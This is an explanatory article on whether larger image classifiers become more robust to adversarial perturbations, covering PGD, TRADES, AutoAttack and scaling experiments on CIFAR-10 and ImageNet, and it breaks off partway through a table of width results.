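# Model size and adversarial robustness: what extra parameters gain, and why the gain stops

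## What adversarial robustness and model size mean, and how they are measured

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible label. Neural networks classify ordinary pictures very well, but someone with access to the network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and adversarial robustness is a network's ability to return the right label despite it. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Under attack, the top network on the public leaderboard RobustBench still labels only 73.71% correctly.

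Suppose a research group trains a network to resist adversarial attacks, then makes it twice as wide and trains it again. To tell whether the wider network is more robust, the group must first decide how to measure robustness and what else may change between the two training runs.

### Attacks, and training against them

An attacker's changes to an image need a sensible limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker free to move every pixel by more than half the brightness scale could turn any photograph a uniform grey. The usual limit is that no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε. Most work on CIFAR-10 sets ε at 8/255, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of a digital photograph. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change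 3,072 numbers. The images within reach form a box around the original, called the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is the size of its largest single entry.

The same paper put the training problem in the form that most later work has used:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Adversarial training alternates between the two. Each step computes new perturbations against the current network, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

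Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, approximates it by repeated small steps:

$$\delta^{t} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta^{t-1}),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the gradient's sign, moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

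A linear classifier on a two-pixel image shows how PGD works. The classifier computes the score s = 4x₁ − 6x₂ and labels the image "cat" when s is positive and "dog" otherwise. The image x = (0.50, 0.30) is a cat, and the classifier labels it correctly, with a score of 2.0 − 1.8 = 0.2. The logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ˢ) is 0.598, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (−1.80, 2.70). PGD follows the signs of the gradient, (−1, +1), so one step with α = 2/255, about 0.0078, darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, giving (0.4922, 0.3078). The score drops to 0.122 and the loss rises to 0.634. Each further step lowers the score by another 0.078. At the third step the score reaches −0.035 and the label changes to "dog". The fourth step brings both pixels to the limit of 8/255, and the projection would undo a fifth. For a linear classifier, this corner of the box has the highest loss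 in the box. In a neural network the gradient changes as the image moves, so attackers take many steps and usually start from a random point in the box.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. In the toy classifier, if no pixel changes by more than some amount, the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ changes by at most 4 + 6 = 10 times that amount, so its constant is 10. An attacker with ε = 8/255 can then shift the score by at most 0.314, which is enough to change the decision on a cat image that scores 0.2 but not on one that scores 0.4. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies the same reasoning to the loss, which an attacker can raise inside the box by at most ε times its local Lipschitz constant. A small constant therefore limits how much an attacker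 can change the score or the loss, but a large one does not necessarily mean that a classifier is easier to fool. Doubling both weights of the toy classifier doubles its constant to 20, but it also doubles every score, so no decision changes.

### The robustness weight

Adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it looks only at the perturbed images. TRADES, the variant that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, splits the loss in two:

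$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term, the clean loss, rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second is a penalty that compares the network's output before and after the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so it is zero when the network gives the same wrong output both times. The robustness weight λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Zhang and colleagues write this weight as 1/λ, while *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) calls it β. Plain adversarial training also has an implicit weight. Wu and colleagues note that if the penalty is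 the rise in loss that the attacker can cause, setting λ to 1 cancels the clean loss and leaves exactly the min-max objective above.

Zhang and colleagues measured what the weight does by training ResNet-18, a modest 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at ten settings. Four of them show the pattern:

| Robustness weight λ | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|
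| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy by about 4 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robustness and lowers ordinary accuracy by 2. The trade-off depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same range of weights lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point. The trade-off may also depend on the size of the network, in which case a weight that suits a small network may not suit a large one.

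Increasing λ without limit pushes training towards a classifier that is stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues construct an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct label alternates at intervals of ε. A classifier that follows the pattern makes no mistakes on unmodified inputs, but an attacker can change all of its predictions. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, so it does better on the robust measure, and a large enough λ favours it.

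### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the yardstick

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated ε. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack already counts as an error. One TRADES network, with λ = 6, has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and a robust accuracy of 53.08%. Out of every 100 test images, it misclassifies about 15 without an attack, misclassifies another 32 only when they are attacked, and classifies 53 correctly even under attack. Changing a network's size can move the first two of these numbers in opposite directions, so Wu and colleagues track perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose prediction, right or wrong, does not change under attack.

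A network is robust on an image only if no perturbation in the box succeeds. A test can try only some of them, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD because, when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but this proved too optimistic for many later defences.

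Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed overestimates of robustness to PGD's fixed step size, its usual loss function, and researchers' habit of relying on PGD alone. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of the standard cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero. In computer arithmetic it can become exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of the network's decisions or making it safer. On one published network, even an improved PGD left accuracy at 79.67% when it used the cross-entropy loss, although the network's true accuracy under attack was at most 40.22%.

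AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to choose. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a ratio of score differences that stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and changes the image by random search, with up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

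Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks, excluding defences that use randomness, and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8, and one defence went from 31.4% to zero. Networks with ordinary adversarial training dropped less, typically by two to five points; the reported accuracy of the TRADES network above was 56.43%. Even drops of this size can change a ranking. Two CIFAR-10 networks with reported accuracies of 58% and 57.4% fell to 53.42% and 54.92%. This matters when comparing a small network with a large one, because the difference between them may be no bigger than the difference between the results of two attacks on the same network.

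AutoAttack has been the common measure ever since, and Bunzel's 2026 survey still uses it. The survey's 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than ordinary training achieves with the same or a similar architecture. Researchers who train many networks often use PGD for interim measurements because it takes far less compute. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) fits its curves to results from a 40-step PGD attack with a better loss function, which gives figures about one point higher than AutoAttack's.

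AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who founded the leaderboard, therefore invite attacks tailored to particular defences. One such attack determined which network is currently first. MeanSparse, a modified network, scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, and Bunzel ranks it first on that number. The tailored attack lowers its score to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network it was built from.

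### What makes a network larger

Most of the evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from WideResNets, a family of networks introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016). They are built from residual blocks. Each block has two convolutional layers, which slide 3 × 3 filters across the image, and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The blocks form three stages, the first at the full resolution of 32 × 32, the second at 16 × 16 and the third at 8 × 8. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a channel. The stages have 16, 32 and 64 channels, all multiplied by a widening factor k.

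The name WRN-34-10 means 34 convolutional layers and a widening factor of 10. Thirty of the layers are in three stages, each with five blocks of two layers, and the other four connect the parts of the network. The three stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels.

The parameter count grows roughly in proportion to depth and to the square of width. A 3 × 3 layer that turns 640 channels into 640 new ones needs a 3 × 3 filter for every pair of input and output channels, or 9 × 640 × 640, about 3.7 million weights. Doubling the width doubles both the input and output channels, so the same layer needs 14.7 million. Adding a block without changing the width adds two more layers of the original size. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's 40-layer networks, widening factors of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues list networks of 28, 58 and 82 layers with a widening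 factor of 12, at 53, 122 and 178 million. Adding one block to each of the three stages therefore adds 13 to 14 million.

Doubling a network's width quadruples its number of parameters. Two sizes that recur throughout the literature are WRN-28-10, with 36 million parameters, and WRN-70-16, with about 267 million.

All of these networks are overparameterised by the usual definition, which means they have more parameters than training examples, usually enough to fit the training data exactly. WRN-28-10, for example, has about 730 parameters for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. But whether a network is overparameterised depends as much on the training data as on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images, and with that many, even WRN-70-16 has fewer parameters than training examples. Adversarial training also makes an exact fit harder,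 because the network has to classify every point in the box around each image correctly.

### Three versions of the question

Whether size helps can mean three different things, and papers with opposite headlines have sometimes answered different ones.

The simplest experiment changes only the network's size. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared 125 variants of WRN-34-10, giving each stage one, three, five, seven or nine blocks. They trained every network the same way, with ten PGD steps of 2/255, and tested each with the same 20-step attack. Any difference between two of these networks must therefore come from architecture or chance. But researchers usually choose training settings using a network of one size, so a larger network may do badly only because those settings don't suit it.

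Retuning the training recipe for each size removes that handicap. The experimenter tunes the robustness weight, and ideally the learning rate and stopping point, separately for the small and the large network, then compares the two at their best. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the fair test of a wide network. It also takes a lot of compute, because every setting tried requires another full training run, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that one step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes nine times the compute of an ordinary step.

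For anyone with a limited compute budget, the relevant comparison is between networks trained with the same total compute. A larger network uses more compute per image. Debenedetti and colleagues count 10.5 billion operations for one pass through WRN-28-10 and 77.6 billion for WRN-70-16. On the same budget, the smaller network can therefore be trained on about seven times as many images, or on the same images seven times as often. The larger network is better only if its extra size reduces the loss more than this extra training would. The compute-optimal size is the one that gives the lowest loss for the budget.

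Whether a wider network is more robust than a narrower one can depend on what the comparison holds constant. The wider network can be less robust at the original robustness weight, more robust after the weight is retuned, and less robust again when the narrower one gets the same amount of compute. Leaderboards hold none of these things constant. The 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack, almost 30 points below the current leader, a WRN-94-16. The leader is far larger, but it also had 300 million synthetic training images and seven more years of improvements in training methods, and the ranking alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

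## Experiments in which larger networks became more robust

The belief that robustness requires large networks rests on a handful of experiments from 2016 to 2024. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and gained robustness to attacks that take a single gradient step. Mądry and colleagues credit that work with noticing that a network's capacity (how complicated a function it can represent) matters, and in 2017 they varied capacity deliberately.

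### The MNIST sweep

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" tests networks of increasing size on handwritten digits. The smallest has 2 filters in its first convolutional layer, 4 in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer after that, and each larger network doubles all three numbers. Each size was trained separately on ordinary digits, on digits perturbed by a single gradient step, and on digits perturbed by PGD. The perturbation limit ε was 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, much looser than the 8/255 usual on CIFAR-10.

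Most of the parameters are weights between the second convolutional layer and the hidden layer. After two doublings, the network has 16 filters, each producing a 7 × 7 grid, and 256 hidden units, so this connection alone has 16 × 49 × 256 weights, or about 200,000. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the results of PGD training off the published graph. Robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose slowly to about 95% at 3 million, fifteen times as many.

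Even those 5 points depend on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a network of the size reached after four doublings, with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units, more thoroughly. It classified 98.8% of unmodified digits correctly and 93.2% under a single run of 40-step PGD, but only 89.3% when the attack took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points. The stronger attack lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, nearly as much as the extra parameters had raised it.

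Larger size did not make up for training on weak attacks. Networks trained on single-step attacks learned to recognise the narrow set of perturbations those attacks produce, but were still vulnerable to PGD. With ordinary training, larger networks resisted single-step attacks better, mostly at small ε.

### Why a network that is too small gives up

The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD, they converged to predicting the same class for every image. With ten digits, that gives a robust accuracy of 10%.

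Arithmetic on the loss shows how this can happen. A network that gives every digit a probability of 1/10 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image. No attack can raise this loss, because the output does not depend on the image. Suppose a small network can defend only half of the images, and gives the correct digit a probability of 99% on those and 1% on the others. Its average loss is 2.31, slightly worse than the constant network's, although it classifies half of the attacked images correctly. Because training minimizes the loss, it can push such a network towards the constant answer. A network large enough to defend 90% of the images has an average loss of about 0.47, so switching to the constant answer would greatly increase its loss. This would also explain why the MNIST curve jumps instead of rising smoothly.

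Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric reason why defending the images takes extra capacity. A classifier divides the space of images into regions separated by decision boundaries. An ordinary classifier has to put only each training image on the correct side of the boundary, while a robust one has to put the whole box of permitted perturbations around the image there.

Three two-pixel images show why a robust classifier can need a more complex boundary than an ordinary one. Place two cats at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.5) and a dog at (0.5, 0.4). A straight line where the second pixel equals 0.45 separates the cats from the dog. If each pixel can change by up to ε = 0.1, each image becomes a square with sides of 0.2. The squares do not overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary cannot be straight. Any straight line with both cat squares on one side also has everything between them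 on that side, including the dog at (0.5, 0.4). The boundary has to run below the first cat's square, rise over the dog's and drop below the second cat's. In a network built from the usual piecewise linear units, each bend in the boundary requires units.

The argument explains why robust classification should require a network of some minimum size. It does not give an estimate of that size for real photographs, because nobody can draw the boxes for them. It also covers only the fit to the training images, so it gives no reason to expect further parameters to help on new images once a network can bend its boundary around every training box.

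### From digits to photographs

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only two sizes, a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide, with roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The wider network fitted the perturbed images better. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. With ordinary training, the same network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. A comparison of two sizes so far apart can show that the larger one is better, but not where between them the improvement occurred or whether it had already stopped.

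*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) concludes that extra capacity brings no real robustness. It describes a similar experiment with progressively wider versions of a network that had four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The wider versions better resisted perturbations computed on other networks, as Mądry and colleagues had also found, but Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack still succeeded. This objection is weaker for networks trained with PGD, because Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, about the same as under ordinary PGD.

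*Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks* (Borji, 2022) later examined the effect of size alone, without adversarial training. Borji trained 26 small convolutional networks, with about 10,000 to 1 million parameters, five times each on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Accuracy under attack rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, though some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones. Borji also divided each network's results by its clean accuracy, because a network that classifies more images correctly has more correct answers to keep under attack. This weakened the relationship with size but did not eliminate it.

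### Deeper networks on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, moved to a much harder dataset, ImageNet. They trained ResNets of five depths using 30-step PGD with ε = 16/255 and tested them with 2,000-step PGD. The attack was targeted, so it had to make the network return one particular wrong class, drawn at random from the 1,000. This is harder than causing just any mistake, so the accuracies look high for such a large ε.

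| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10 steps | Robust accuracy, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 46.7% |

The longest attack lowered every network's robust accuracy by about 10 points, but the gap between the shallowest and deepest networks hardly changed, from 4.8 points after 10 steps to 4.5 after 2,000. This is good evidence that the deeper networks were more robust, and not just harder for a weak attack to search. Each doubling of depth added about 2.2 points of robust accuracy. Xie and Yuille give no parameter counts, but the number of parameters grows roughly in proportion to depth, so the gain per doubling of parameters should be similar.

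Going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under ordinary training. Xie and Yuille concluded that a network usually considered deep still underfits perturbed images, which form a more complicated set than the originals. This is the boundary argument applied to photographs. If it is right, gains should continue until the network is large enough to fit the perturbed images.

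Other choices mattered about as much as depth. Changing how the network normalised its internal signals during the last ten epochs of training improved ResNet-152 by 3 points, a larger gain than from doubling the depth. Halving the batch size, the number of images in each training step, from 4,096 to 2,048 added another 1.1 points. All the deeper networks used the change in normalisation but kept the batch size of 4,096, so the experiment does not show whether the best batch size is the same at 638 layers as at 152.

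### Twelve sizes on CIFAR-10

In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) noted that no controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 had yet varied both the depth and the width of WideResNets. Rice and colleagues had already seen wider networks do better, despite overfitting. Gowal and colleagues trained twelve sizes with 10-step PGD, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. For the final test, they combined two attacks from AutoAttack with another strong attack, at ε = 8/255. Each cell in the table below gives robust accuracy without the extra images, then with them.

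| Layers | Widening factor 10 | Widening factor 15 | Widening factor 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80% / 58.41% | 51.79% / 59.81% | 51.78% / 59.90% |
| 34 | 51.18% / 58.52% | 51.12% / 59.61% | 52.91% / 60.90% |
| 40 | 51.89% / 59.47% | 52.18% / 60.44% | 53.19% / 60.97% |
| 46 | 52.02% / 59.40% | 52.74% / 60.56% | 53.24% / 61.14% |

The largest network is the most robust in both settings, but the gains are small and irregular. At 28 layers, raising the widening factor from 15 to 20 adds nearly 80% more parameters but almost no robustness. Adding layers helped more. WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as WRN-28-20 but is 0.96 points more robust without the extra images and 0.66 points more robust with them.

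Gowal and colleagues trained the smallest network ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by ±0.23 points without the extra images and ±0.25 with them, so a difference of 0.3 points between two cells could easily be chance. For every other size they trained two networks and kept the one that did better on separate validation images. This gave the larger networks a slight advantage over the smallest, whose score was an average. The gain of 2.4 points from the smallest to the largest network is too big for either effect to explain.

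The gain from size is still much smaller than the gain from data. The extra images added 7.6 points to the smallest network, which then beat the largest network trained without them by more than 5 points.

Gowal and colleagues then combined everything that had helped. They trained a WRN-70-16 with TRADES, a smoother activation function, a running average of the network's weights and a higher share of extra images in each batch. It reached 65.87%, then a record and 7.5 points above their baseline WRN-28-10. But a WRN-28-10 with the improved recipe reached 62.76%, so more than half of the rise needed no extra parameters. Even the remaining 3.1 points may not be due to size alone, because Gowal and colleagues preferred a learning-rate schedule that worked better for networks larger than WRN-28-10.

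### Vision transformers with up to a billion parameters

Until 2024 the largest adversarially trained image classifiers had about 200 million parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, raised that to a billion with a method called AdvXL. They used vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process the patches together instead of sliding filters across it. Most of the training used shrunken images and one or two attack steps, followed by a short final stage with full-size images and three steps. They estimated that training their largest model at full resolution and full attack strength throughout would have taken about twenty times as much compute.

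Their comparison of sizes used ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, which in their standard forms have about 87, 304 and 632 million parameters. On ImageNet, ViT-B reached a robust accuracy of 52.5% under 20-step PGD and ViT-L reached 54.7%. ViT-H used more than three times the compute of ViT-L but gained only 0.2 points in robust accuracy, reaching 54.9%, while its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher.

The plateau disappeared when Wang and colleagues added ImageNet-21K, a labelled collection of about 13 million images. With the added data and longer training, ViT-L reached 58.3% and ViT-H 60.5%. Doubling the parameters now added 2.2 points, up from 0.2. They concluded that larger models need a larger training set to show their advantage. ViT-L gained 1.4 points from ImageNet-21K even when it trained on the same number of samples as before, so the variety of the images mattered as well as the length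 of training.

The final models trained on DataComp-1B, about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. Under AutoAttack with ε = 4/255, ViT-H reached 69.8% and the billion-parameter ViT-g reached 71.0%, both with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The previous record was 59.6%, set by a network with 197 million parameters. This is the largest jump in the ImageNet results, but the new models also used a thousand times as many training images and about twelve times the compute. The experiment included no small network trained on the same data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from size.

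Later work has mostly applied adversarial training to CLIP models, which learn to match pictures to captions using an image encoder and a text encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes CLIP models as large as ViT-H that were adversarially trained on DataComp-1B. The largest took about a week to train on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. The few comparisons between sizes are less encouraging than those of Wang and colleagues. In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), the ViT-g model did worse on ImageNet, possibly because it trained with a smaller batch size. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares image encoders inside models that answer in text. The AdvXL versions of ViT-H and ViT-g score close to each other on several tests, and a ViT-L with CLIP training beats both under attack, so the kind of training can outweigh a large difference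 in size at this scale.

### The gain per doubling

Dividing each gain by the number of times the parameter count doubled makes the experiments easier to compare, though their datasets and attacks still differ.

| Experiment | Sizes | Attack and ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.2M to 3M | PGD, 0.3 | not compared | about 90% to 95% | 1.3 |
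| Xie and Yuille, ImageNet | 152 to 638 layers | targeted PGD, 16/255 | 62.1% to 67.2% | 42.2% to 46.7% | 2.2 (depth) |
| Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 36M to 186M | combined attacks, 8/255 | 84.85% to 87.32% | 50.80% to 52.91% | 0.9 |
| The same, with extra images | 36M to 186M | combined attacks, 8/255 | 90.93% to 92.14% | 58.41% to 60.90% | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet | ViT-B to ViT-L | PGD, 4/255 | 73.0% to 74.8% | 52.5% to 54.7% | 1.2 |
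| The same | ViT-L to ViT-H | PGD, 4/255 | 74.8% to 76.5% | 54.7% to 54.9% | 0.2 |
| The same, with ImageNet-21K | ViT-L to ViT-H | PGD, 4/255 | 77.2% to 79.0% | 58.3% to 60.5% | 2.1 |
| The same, with DataComp-1B | ViT-H to ViT-g | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 83.9% to 83.9% | 69.8% to 71.0% | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The last row has a range because Wang and colleagues list ViT-H at 304 million parameters, which is the standard size of ViT-L. The higher figure is based on the usual size of ViT-H, 632 million.

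Once a network is large enough to avoid collapse, doubling its size has typically added one or two points of robust accuracy. Differences in design can add more. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that minor changes to the architecture and training scheme had a significant effect on robustness, particularly using a few convolutions in place of the layer that cuts the image into patches. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a robust accuracy of 44.4% for a ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design with 29 million parameters, and 38.1% for an older Wide-ResNet-50-2 with 69 million.

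Xie and Yuille, and Wang and colleagues, report only one result per size, which makes gains this small hard to measure. The sweeps also include too few sizes to locate a threshold. The ImageNet sweep has only three transformers, so the evidence for its apparent plateau comes from a single network, ViT-H, which differed from ViT-L in patch size and in the number of attack steps during training as well as in parameters.

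A larger network's robust accuracy can rise partly because its clean accuracy is higher, as Borji's normalisation suggested. In Xie and Yuille's experiment, 68.0% of the images that ResNet-152 classified correctly stayed correct under attack, compared with 69.5% for ResNet-638. If that share had stayed the same, robust accuracy would still have risen by about 3.5 points instead of 4.5, because the deeper network classified more clean images correctly. Between ViT-L and ViT-H on ImageNet alone, the share fell from 73.1% to 71.8%, although robust accuracy rose slightly.

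## Why wider networks can lose robustness under an unchanged training recipe

Wu and colleagues found settings in which the larger network did slightly worse with an unchanged training recipe, whereas in the experiments described so far it usually did better. They trained 34-layer WideResNets with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10 on CIFAR-10, ran every experiment three times, and tested each network with 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. With TRADES and the customary robustness weight of λ = 6, robust accuracy fell from 54.45% at width 5 to 54.18% at width 10, even though the wider network has roughly four times as many parameters.

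The two terms of the training loss suggest a reason. At λ = 6, WRN-34-10 reaches a lower clean loss than WRN-34-1, as expected with about a hundred times as many parameters, but its robustness penalty is higher. Wu and colleagues rule out overfitting, in which a network does well on its training images and badly on new ones, because the gap appears during training itself. Training produces a different balance between the two terms in the wider network.

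A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a narrow network reaches a clean loss of 0.90 and a penalty of 0.10. With the penalty weighted by λ = 6, its total loss is 0.90 + 6 × 0.10 = 1.50. A wider network can reach either a clean loss of 0.50 with a penalty of 0.12, or a clean loss of 0.70 with a penalty of 0.09. At λ = 6 these options total 1.22 and 1.24, so training favours the first. Its penalty is worse than the narrow network's, whereas the second option would have improved both terms. At λ = 9 the totals are 1.58 and 1.51, so training favours the second.

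### Correct, stable and robust images

If a network returns the correct label everywhere in the box around an image, it classifies the original correctly and no perturbation changes the label. The reverse also holds. Wu and colleagues write this as an identity between sets of images:

$$S_{\text{robust}} = S_{\text{correct}} \cap S_{\text{stable}}$$

Adding perturbation stability, the share of stable images, to clean accuracy counts the robust images twice and leaves out the images that are neither correct nor stable. Robust accuracy is therefore

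$$\text{robust} = \text{clean} + \text{stable} - 100\% + \text{neither}$$

At λ = 6 the three networks divide the test images as follows. The last three rows follow from the published figures by subtraction.

| Share of test images | Width 1 | Width 5 | Width 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (clean accuracy) | 76.26% | 84.44% | 84.90% |
| Stable (perturbation stability) | 69.33% | 68.27% | 67.25% |
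| Correct and stable (robust accuracy) | 47.81% | 54.45% | 54.18% |
| Correct but unstable | 28.45% | 29.99% | 30.72% |
| Wrong but stable | 21.52% | 13.82% | 13.07% |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.22% | 1.74% | 2.03% |

Going from width 5 to width 10 raises clean accuracy by 0.46 points, lowers stability by 1.02 points and raises the last row by 0.29 points, so robust accuracy falls by 0.27 points. Going from width 1 to width 5 also lowers stability by about a point, but the 8-point gain in clean accuracy far outweighs that loss. Wu and colleagues conclude that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy results from it.

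Perturbation stability fell with every increase in width at all eleven robustness weights tested. Part of this decline comes from how stability is measured. Wrong predictions that don't change count as stable, and they are common. PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so when an image is already misclassified, it tends to push the output further from the correct label and leave the wrong one in place. WRN-34-1 keeps its label on 91% of the images it misclassifies, but on only 63% of those it classifies correctly. A wider network that corrects some of these errors will lose some stability for this reason alone.

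Counting only correctly classified images removes this effect. With TRADES at λ = 6, the share of these images that survive the attack rises from 62.7% at width 1 to 64.5% at width 5, then drops to 63.8% at width 10. With plain adversarial training, the share falls from 62.1% to 59.3% to 58.5% over the same widths. So wider networks do lose stability with plain adversarial training, but with TRADES they lose it only between widths 5 and 10, and only slightly.

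### How close the results come to a joint fall

If wider networks traded stability for clean accuracy, robust accuracy would fall while clean accuracy rose. A fall in both would be a different and more serious failure. In Wu and colleagues' results, the closest case to a fall in both is plain adversarial training (λ = 1), which they tested along with four higher values of λ.

| λ | Clean accuracy, width 5 | Clean accuracy, width 10 | Robust accuracy, width 5 | Robust accuracy, width 10 |
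|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 85.82 ± 0.01% | 85.62 ± 0.81% | 50.87 ± 0.42% | 50.12 ± 0.13% |
| 1.25 | 84.73 ± 0.22% | 86.25 ± 0.12% | 53.10 ± 0.09% | 51.97 ± 0.46% |
| 1.50 | 84.35 ± 0.19% | 85.50 ± 0.57% | 54.15 ± 0.03% | 53.25 ± 0.52% |
| 1.75 | 83.95 ± 0.30% | 85.52 ± 0.24% | 54.36 ± 0.14% | 53.65 ± 0.80% |
| 2.00 | 83.49 ± 0.06% | 85.41 ± 0.13% | 54.10 ± 0.15% | 55.78 ± 0.22% |

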